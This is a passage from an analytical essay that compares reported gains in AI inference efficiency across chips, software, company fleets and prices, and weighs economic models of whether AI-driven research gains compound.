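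The developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, claim a fivefold gain for the same model on the GB300. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* explains that this figure compares April's software without speculative decoding to June's software with it. The gain is 2.1 times when neither version uses speculative decoding (at 40 tokens per second per user) and 2.6 times when both do (at 80). These gains still include the effect of switching part of the model to 4-bit arithmetic, which the developers say reduces accuracy only negligibly.

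Efficiency gains from software can level off as the software matures. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that the output of Nvidia's older H200 on DeepSeek-R1, using Nvidia's serving software, did not change in the four months after October 2025, and attributes this to the chip already being close to its theoretical peak. Over the same months, the newer B200's output doubled at some response speeds.

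Short periods of rapid progress are therefore a poor basis for yearly forecasts. If the B200's gain of 1.7 times in six weeks continued for a year, output would rise about 100-fold, well beyond what the chip's arithmetic and memory bandwidth allow. To estimate how close current software comes to those limits, Epoch AI fitted a theoretical model of inference to 111 InferenceX runs. It found that Nvidia chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. These losses, together with a fixed delay at each step, reduce the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. Software that eliminated all these losses would raise output by a factor of 1.6 for prompts of 8,000 tokens, with the same model and number formats. The gain could be larger for long prompts, which depend more on bandwidth, but some of the apparent loss is communication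 between chips that software cannot eliminate.

### Several figures for one chip

Published gains for the GB200 range from 1.2 to 5 times, all from software and on DeepSeek or similar mixture-of-experts models. Patel and colleagues measured a 20% rise in maximum throughput in a little over a month. NVIDIA reports up to 2.8 times as much output per chip in three months, and elsewhere a gain of up to 5 times in four months for low-latency workloads. These gains apply at different response speeds and probably cover overlapping periods, so they should not be multiplied together.

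According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*, NVIDIA also reports that tokens per megawatt rose fourfold "in only a few months" on unchanged GB200 racks. The test used DeepSeek-R1 with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each. To achieve the gain, NVIDIA simulated more than 250,000 configurations and used about 1.4 million GPU hours for testing, or 160 GPUs running for a year. The company says that more than 90% of the 38 main improvements also apply to other models. If so, a large operator could quickly make up the GPU hours used in the search, but it could not expect another fourfold gain from the same improvements.

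InferenceX also directly tests whether separate gains multiply. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X was competitive with the B200 when it used 8-bit numbers and separate chips for prefill and decode, and that it performed decently with 4-bit numbers on a single machine. It fell far behind when they combined 4-bit numbers with separate prefill and decode. At high response speeds, this combination was even slower than a single machine, although in theory it should have performed much better. Patel and colleagues blame unfinished kernels and communication software, so AMD may recover the missing gain. For now, multiplying the two separate gains would overestimate the combined system's output.

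Speed measurements can also miss a broken model. Shan and colleagues found that one of NVIDIA's kernels was written for layers 4,096 numbers wide, while the new DeepSeek model's layers were 7,168 wide. NVIDIA's engineers had removed the error message without adding support for the larger width. For more than a week, the default settings ran without crashing immediately but produced invalid text, and SemiAnalysis wrote the correction.

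### Company fleets

Measurements of a company's own fleet cover real requests, but they usually reflect changes to models, chips and software together. The most detailed account is Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, including the energy used by the AI chips, their host computers, idle machines held in reserve, and cooling. Google says energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, and attributes a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to better use of its machines.

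Google did not hold the model, prompts or answer length constant. The median also barely reflects the most demanding requests, such as long reasoning tasks, which may use a large share of the energy. A service's median could therefore fall while its mean energy use per request stayed the same or rose.

Google's starting point was also high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours implies that the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. Oviedo and colleagues estimated 0.31 watt-hours for a median query to a large model on H100 chips, before any of their proposed improvements. The two studies cover different services, but the comparison suggests much of Google's gain came from replacing an energy-intensive early service. A company that already uses about 0.3 watt-hours per query has no comparable waste to remove.

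Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported a smaller gain in February 2026. He told investors that the company had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025 through better models, greater efficiency and higher utilisation. That is a 4.5-fold gain in output per dollar. He did not define the unit, and Google's energy study also covers the first five months of 2025, so the two gains should not be multiplied.

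Microsoft's figure comes closest to measuring a mature fleet with its chips held constant. Satya Nadella told investors in July 2025 that software improvements alone had produced 90% more tokens from the same GPU over the past year for the GPT-4o family, then the company's most heavily used models. In October he reported a rise of more than 30% in tokens per GPU for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and in January 2026 a rise of 50% for one of the largest workloads, OpenAI models serving Microsoft's Copilot products. The later figures cover different models, so they cannot be combined with the first into a single series, but they show that large gains continued after GPT-4o, perhaps partly because each new model gave engineers new software to tune.

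A factor of 1.9 a year falls between the H200's flat result and most of the launch-period gains on MLPerf and InferenceX, as one would expect from a fleet that runs both old and new models. Microsoft has not published its response speeds or number formats, so some of the gain could have come from serving users more slowly or using fewer bits per number.

### From one chip generation to the next

In NVIDIA's best-known comparison, GB300 racks achieve up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), on DeepSeek-R1. That figure applies to low-latency workloads, in which each user receives tokens quickly. NVIDIA reports smaller ratios for three newer models in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, and a smaller one for recorded coding sessions by AI agents in *Up to 30x More Work Per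 Watt*. In the MLPerf round of September 2025, NVIDIA reported only about a fivefold advantage per chip.

| Test | Measure | GB300 compared with Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MLPerf offline | Per chip | About 5 |
| Kimi K2.6, InferenceX | Per watt | Up to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | Per megawatt | Up to 15 |
| GLM5.1, InferenceX | Per watt | Up to 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, InferenceX | Per watt | Up to 25 |
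| DeepSeek-R1, low latency | Per megawatt | Up to 50 |

Response speed accounts for much of the range, because serving each user faster requires smaller batches. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut output per chip from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. On an older system, output per chip starts to fall steeply at a lower speed.

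Suppose an old chip produces 1,180 tokens per second when each user receives 25 tokens per second, and a new chip produces 5,900, a fivefold advantage. At 150 tokens per second per user, the old chip can serve hardly anyone and produces 20, while the new one still produces 1,000, a 50-fold advantage. At 260, the old chip cannot provide the service, so the ratio has no limit. Each ratio is correct for customers who want that speed, but a site that mainly runs overnight jobs would gain fivefold.

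The advantage can also shrink as speed rises. Patel and colleagues found that a GPU in a GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens per second per user, but almost no more at 130. The processors are similar, but the rack links 72 of them, while a B200 server links eight. At high speeds, batches are small enough to fit within one server, so the rack's extra links no longer help. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reported an advantage of up to 4.4 times at 125 tokens per second per user. The tests may have used different settings, but the contrast shows that serving software can greatly change what appears to be a hardware advantage.

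Number formats widen the range further. Patel and colleagues report that the GB300 outperformed the H100 by up to 65 times when both used 8-bit numbers, and by up to 100 times when only the GB300 switched to 4-bit numbers. If both maximums occur at similar response speeds, the format accounts for a factor of about 1.5. The size of the gain also depends on whether it is measured per chip or per watt. A GB300 chip is rated at 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100, so its gain per watt of rated power is about half its gain per chip. The fivefold MLPerf result is therefore about 2.5-fold per watt.

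That MLPerf result came from the GB300's first round, when its software was new. Its offline result improved by a factor of 1.68 over the next six months, which would raise the ratio to about 8 per chip, or 4 per watt, if Hopper's output stayed flat, as the H200's did on InferenceX. For an operator who cares more about total output than speed, a factor of about 4 is a better guide than 50.

Estimates for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, already show the same spread. In MLPerf, it reaches up to 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 rack, without adjusting for power. CoreWeave claims it produces 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. NVIDIA claims up to 30 times as many as the GB300 for coding agents, although Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* notes that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

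*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) is the most useful independent comparison, although its Rubin measurements come from the vendors. It found a gain of 5.4 times per megawatt and 5 times per dollar on DeepSeek-R1 over a GB200 running July 2026 software. The gap was wider against the GB200's early software from 2025, which may explain part of the difference from CoreWeave's figure.

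Choosing a favourable test at each step could also inflate NVIDIA's claim of a millionfold gain over six generations. In the article that makes the claim, NVIDIA reports gains of up to 50 times from Hopper to Blackwell and up to 10 times from Blackwell to Rubin, which multiply to 500. Gains of 4 and 5.4 times for the same steps would multiply to about 22. Both calculations are rough because the second step starts from the GB200 rather than the GB300, but the choice of tests changes the total by a factor of more than 20 over two generations.

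InferenceX is more independent than NVIDIA's own tests, but NVIDIA lends systems to SemiAnalysis, and engineers from both NVIDIA and AMD help tune the software. The results are therefore a good measure of what specialists can achieve, and an ordinary operator may achieve less.

### What prices add

The longest record is of the prices customers pay for a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracked the cheapest model able to reach a set score on each of several benchmarks. The price per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Most of the fastest declines started in 2024, so they cover short periods.

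In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To try to isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which competing companies can serve, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left a gain of about 3 times a year.

The difference between 3 and 10 shows how much a price can depend on things other than efficiency. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens that cost it $2 to produce. A year later, competition has forced the price down to $1, and the cost has fallen to 50 cents. The price has fallen tenfold, but efficiency has improved only fourfold. The rest of the decline came from the company's profit margin, which fell from 80% to 50% and can't keep falling at that rate.

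Suppliers' profit margins also affect the cost of a token. Shan and colleagues attribute part of the Jalapeño chip's cost advantage to Broadcom's margins, which are lower than Nvidia's. Switching to a supplier with lower margins reduces the cost of a token without saving any electricity. Companies also charge more for fast responses, so the average price can rise when customers choose a faster service, even if the chips have become more efficient.

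Price series for a fixed score also include all of the savings from switching to a smaller model. Those savings are real for a customer whose task has not changed, but a customer who always buys the newest and largest model may see no fall in price. Longer tasks can offset much of the saving on each token.

### Comparing the figures

The yearly rates in the table assume steady growth over each period. For chip generations, the periods are the approximate intervals between launches.

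| Source | Period | What was held fixed | Multiplier | Yearly rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 on InferenceX | October 2025 to February 2026 | Chip, model, serving program | 1.0 | 1.0 | SemiAnalysis |
| Microsoft, GPT-4o family | Year to July 2025 | Chip, model family | 1.9 | 1.9 | Microsoft |
| GB300 on MLPerf, DeepSeek-R1 offline | September 2025 to April 2026 | Chip, model | 1.68 | 2.8 | NVIDIA and partners |
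| GB300 on MLPerf, DeepSeek-R1 server | September 2025 to April 2026 | Chip, model, response limits | 2.77 | 7.7 | NVIDIA and partners |
| B200 on InferenceX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | Chip, model, response speed | 1.7 | Period too short | SemiAnalysis |
| OpenAI, serving cost | Not stated | Chips | 1.25 | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Alphabet, Gemini serving cost | 2025 | Undefined unit of service | 4.5 | 4.5 | Alphabet |
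| Google, median Gemini prompt | May 2024 to May 2025 | Product only | 33 | 33 | Google |
| Hopper to GB300, per watt | About 3 years | Model, power | 10 to 50 | 2.2 to 3.7 | NVIDIA, mostly from InferenceX |
| GB200 to Vera Rubin, per megawatt | About 1.5 years | Model, power | 5.4 | 3.1 | SemiAnalysis, from vendors' results |
| Price of a fixed score, Epoch AI | To early 2025 | Benchmark score | Varies | 50 (median) | Epoch AI |
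| Price of a fixed score, Gundlach and colleagues | To 2025 | Benchmark score | Varies | 5 to 10 | Gundlach and colleagues |

The first five rows cover the same chips and can be compared if the reader allows for the age of the software. Microsoft's 1.9 is the best guide to gains across a large fleet over a full year. The MLPerf figures cover the first months after a chip's release, and the H200 results show that later gains may be small.

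The two rows on chip generations compare different chips using the same power. Multiplying their gains by the GB300's software gains would count some progress twice, because the best results for each generation already include tuned software. The figures from Alphabet and Google may include new chips as well as better models and software, so they shouldn't be combined with the other figures. Prices should be compared separately because they include profit margins.

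The sources credit AI with very few of these gains. The SGLang developers list their changes and thank dozens of people by name, and Shan and colleagues credit thousands of hours of engineering for the progress on DeepSeek V4. Some of those engineers may have used coding assistants without saying so. SemiAnalysis says AI agents speed up the tuning of TileRT, a program for very fast decoding, but only within known templates. It says new kinds of optimisation still need experts.

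OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs is the only whole-service inference gain in the table that a company has partly credited to an AI model. Three such cuts, compounded, would match Microsoft's 90% gain from software in a year.

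## Whether efficiency gains speed up the next gains

Microsoft's software gains and OpenAI's cut in serving costs could both come from engineers making steady progress, without earlier gains speeding up later ones. In the proposed feedback loop for inference, cheaper tokens let a company run more AI research agents, which find further savings that make tokens cheaper still. Some of the gain can be lost at each step.

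| Step | What can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Better efficiency makes tokens cheaper | The improvement may cover only part of the service |
| The company runs more AI research | Customers may use the freed capacity instead |
| More research finds more savings | Experiments need chips and time, and the easiest ideas run out |
| The savings reach the working service | Engineers must test new code, train new models or wait for new chips |

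Cheaper tokens also don't make a model more capable. METR (2026) suggests that new models often reach scores that would have been almost impossible for an earlier model at any cost. If so, a model that can't solve a research problem today may still be unable to solve it when tokens cost a tenth as much.

### Forethought's three loops

The case for very large compounding assumes that AI systems eventually do all the research. In March 2025, Forethought divided this compounding into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the ways a model uses computing power while it runs. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker ASML, so that the same factories produce better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips.

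| Loop | Main delay | Odds that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ times, with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects the feedback loops to operate together. It puts the odds of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three loops. It multiplies the loops' individual room for growth to get a combined 10¹⁸ times for the first two and 10²³ times for all three. It calls these numbers very rough, and the odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict.

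Whether efficiency gains speed up the next gains depends on how much progress extra research produces. If doubling the research input more than doubles AI efficiency, more than twice as much AI labour is available to work on the next doubling, which arrives sooner. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose that research speed is proportional to the amount of AI labour and that one doubling of efficiency took 12 months. The next doubling would then take about 10.7 months at 1.2, about 7 months at 3.6 and about 34 months at 0.4. The range is therefore consistent with anything from rapid acceleration to a sharp slowdown.

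Only the software loop can raise the output of existing chips, and the figure of 10¹² for its potential gain counts only training efficiency. Forethought compares a hypothetical human-level model trained with 10²⁹ operations to human learning, which takes about 10²⁴, and assumes that training could become 10⁷ times more efficient than human learning. We can infer little from this about how many more tokens a joule could produce. Epoch AI estimated that, with the model and number formats fixed, better software could gain only a factor of about 1.6 on GB200 racks for prompts of 8,000 tokens.

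### When a loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the research. It measures each step in the feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The loop's strength is the product of these elasticities, so one weak step can make the whole loop weak. If 1% better algorithms made a model 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability sped up discovery by 0.6%, the loop's strength would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

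Past discoveries can also make new ones easier or harder to find, so the economists add that effect to the loop's strength. If the total exceeds 1, algorithms improve at a rising percentage rate even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. If it equals 1, the rate stays constant, and below 1 it falls. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the effect of past discoveries alone is well below 1, so steady progress has needed ever more research.

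Their calibration multiplies three terms. The first is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. The last is the response of capability to better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, models gain about 6.5 points each time their training compute grows 2.7-fold, and the economists assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle term, *x*, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. Acceleration sustains itself if:

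1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, or *x* > 0.15

One more point of capability must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point.

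The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point. A rate of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. But the effect per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models.

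The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues take their threefold annual gain in algorithms from a 2024 study of the first stage of training, but they also list a 2026 estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, of a tenfold gain across the entire development process. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research effort also more than triples, the threshold rises again. In a METR note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

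### What cheaper inference adds to research

This calibration covers training efficiency. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add inference efficiency as a second loop. More efficient inference yields more AI labour from the same chips, and that labour can then improve both training and inference. The strengths of the two loops add up, so the total could pass the threshold even if the training loop alone falls short.

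The effect of cheaper inference on research effort depends on inference's share of research spending. A company that spends its research budget well gets the same progress from an extra dollar of inference as from an extra dollar of salaries or experiments. If inference is 10% of the budget, buying 1% more of it costs 0.1% of the budget and adds about 0.1% to research effort. The elasticity of research effort with respect to inference is therefore 0.1, the same as inference's share. If that elasticity also holds for large changes, cutting the price of inference tenfold multiplies research effort by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. With a 30% share, the factor is 10^0.3, or about 2.

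The constant-elasticity assumption fails if experiments are the bottleneck. In the extreme case, every unit of AI labour needs a fixed amount of experiments and staff time, so extra AI labour alone achieves nothing. The company can still spend its savings on more of everything. If AI labour accounts for 10% of research spending, research that used to cost $100 now costs $91, so the same budget buys 1.1 times as much. This gain also disappears if the company can't get more chips for experiments.

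| Inference's share of research spending | Constant elasticity | Fixed proportions, savings buy more of everything | Fixed proportions, no more chips or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 1.82 | 1 |

Developers don't publish the true share, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. They quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. The statement doesn't give the final share or cover salaries and other spending.

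Extra research effort speeds up the next gain only if effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding that gain. Suppose the last tenfold gain in inference efficiency took 24 months and the next needs twice as much research, with staff and chips unchanged. With an inference share of 10%, the last gain makes research 1.26 times as fast, so the next takes 24 × 2 ÷ 1.26, or about 38 months. With a share of 30%, research becomes twice as fast, and the next gain takes 24 months again. Each gain would cut the cost of tokens tenfold in either case, but the gains would come faster only if the inference share were above 30%.

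### What extra spending on agents has found

METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips, to test the returns to AI research. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that this took 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000, and that a further 1% improvement now costs about $2,500 in human labour.

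METR then let six models work alone on a record from March 2026, each for up to five days and $10,000. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were worth adopting. METR also calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which it achieves as much as people would for the same money. The model achieves more than people only below that budget. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

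These horizons are sensitive to the assumed cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. Even $14,400 is much less than the $250,000 of work people had put in.

The breakdown of costs matters more for the inference loop. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have made those runs only 10% to 30% cheaper. METR attributes part of this to its set-up, which gave each agent constant access to 32 GPUs and probably encouraged wasteful experiments. But it doubts that lower costs would have changed the horizons dramatically or raised the best speed-up. One of the human contributors told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute", and most of the roughly 650 variants GPT-5.5 produced were small adjustments to the same few settings.

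Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the inference loop is currently weak. However, their test covers only one small training problem and agents working without people. Testing an inference kernel usually costs less than testing a change to training, so experiments may take a smaller share of the cost of inference work, though agents in Amazon's kernel search still had to queue for GPUs. Later models may also do better. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that survived retesting, whereas the other four models found some. The news site The Decoder notes that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance.

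### Growth spurts

Inference software takes few resources to test, so it is one of the first areas where AI is likely to speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues expect a smaller boost for model architectures, which take a lot of resources to test. They call the likely result a "growth spurt", in which AI quickly improves one component until a component it hasn't improved or a natural limit stops the overall gain.

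Suppose two components each use half of a system's compute, and AI doubles the efficiency of one every year while the other stays the same.

| Year | Efficiency of the improving component | Efficiency of the whole system | Gain in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.88 | 6% |

Progress on the improving component never slows, but by Amdahl's law the whole system can't become more than twice as efficient. The feedback weakens because further gains in that component free up less and less computing power for research. Growth picks up again only if AI starts to improve the other component too.

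A ceiling has the same effect on a single component. Cunningham and colleagues note that if kernels run at 50% efficiency, their efficiency can only double. If an AI system raised it to 75% in its first year, a 1.5-fold gain, at most a 1.33-fold gain would remain for all later years. Other algorithms have much more room to improve. The training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. To last, a loop that starts with kernels must therefore move on to the design and training of models.

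Forethought considers a similar pattern plausible on a much larger scale. In its "bumpy" scenario, AI-driven software progress accelerates rapidly, slows after about a thousandfold gain, and gives way to slower feedback loops in chip technology and production.

An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that customers pay for. AI could become far better at optimising code, where a program can score every attempt, without becoming much better at work that is hard to score. An AI company would then produce more tokens per joule, but each token might be only slightly more useful than before.

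### The time to go round the loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. Toby Ord of Oxford University argues that singularities are harder to achieve than economic models of this kind suggest, because feedback comes in steps that each take time.

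Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the loop the generation time. If it stays fixed, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date, so growth can be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite by that date. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many improvements to fit into a finite period.

Suppose the first round of a loop takes 12 months and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. All the rounds together would take 12 ÷ 0.1, or 120 months, so infinitely many would fit into ten years. If no round can take less than three months, the loop reaches that minimum after about 14 rounds, nearly eight years in. From then on, it completes four rounds a year. If each round makes the system 20% more efficient, yearly growth rises from a factor of 1.2 to about 2.1 and stays there. Ord finds this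 kind of path quite plausible, with growth accelerating for a while, settling at a faster but steady rate, and eventually levelling off at some limit.

Generation times vary enormously between improvement loops. An agent can redesign its own scaffold, the instructions and tools around the model, in seconds. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly because they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

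The same trade-off applies to software and chips. Jalapeño needed about 22 months from the first logic design to its planned deployment, enough time for seven three-month rounds of software improvement. If each round improves efficiency by 10%, seven rounds multiply it by 1.95, compared with 1.7 for one better chip over the same period. But if software can improve efficiency by only another factor of 1.6, it reaches that limit after five rounds, or 15 months. Further gains must then come from new models or from better chips, which take longer to develop but have more room for improvement.

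Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a limit on how fast gains can grow from the same delay. In his model, a reproduction number, *R*, compares the extra research productivity from an improvement with the rise in difficulty that follows. When *R* exceeds 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, but it can multiply by at most *R* per cycle, however much research a company does. If *R* is 1.5, the gain can grow by a factor of about 5 a year with a three-month cycle, but only 1.25 a year with a 22-month cycle.

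In Burtsev's model, adding researchers or computing power speeds up progress without changing *R*, so fast progress alone is not evidence of feedback. Detecting feedback requires comparing successive cycles to see whether each improvement raises research productivity more than enough to offset the increased difficulty of the work. Studying only one company can also mislead, because if improvements spread between companies, the industry can have an *R* above 1 even when no single company does.

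Ord's argument makes the 15% threshold a weaker test. A loop's strength may later rise above or fall below the threshold, so he treats a local measurement as limited evidence. The outcome is also very sensitive to small differences near the threshold, and the gap between 9% and 15% is small given how noisy capability measurements are.

### Demand, revenue and new chips

Lower token prices can also fund further progress by raising revenue. If a company halves its price and customers use three times as many tokens, its revenue rises by half. It can spend the extra money on chips for research, training and serving customers, and better models can then bring in more revenue. If usage rises by only half, revenue falls by a quarter, although profit may still rise because costs are lower.

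Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this economic loop is operating within AI companies, but they expect it to be slower than the software loop. It also adds infrastructure rather than getting more from existing infrastructure, so shortages of chips and power delay it. Politics can delay it too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition caused at least 20 American data-centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Investors still supply most of the money developers spend, so budgets depend on expected revenue as well as current sales.

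The Jevons paradox, the rebound in use when costs fall, undercuts energy savings. Suppose a 100-megawatt site becomes three times as efficient. If demand for tokens stays the same, the site can meet it with 33 megawatts. If demand grows to five times its previous level, meeting it would take 167 megawatts.

The rebound doesn't reduce the gain in output. With 100 megawatts, the site still produces three times as many tokens, and customers want all of them. But research has to compete with customers for capacity. Suppose a company with a fixed power supply uses 80% of its inference capacity for customers and 20% for research agents, and efficiency then doubles. If the company serves customers first, the amount of AI research depends on how fast customer demand grows.

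| Growth in customers' demand | Capacity that customers use | AI research compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 6 times |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 4 times |
| 2 times | 80% | 2 times |
| 2.4 times | 96% | 0.4 times |
| 2.5 times | 100% | None |

When demand grows as fast as efficiency, research gets the full doubling. When demand grows much faster, a company that always puts customers first does less AI research than before the improvement. Epoch AI's imperfect proxies suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, well above Microsoft's 1.9-fold yearly gain from software. The outcomes in the lower rows are therefore a realistic risk for a company that can't add chips or power. The company can protect its research by raising prices or limiting customers' use, but it may then earn less to spend on new chips.
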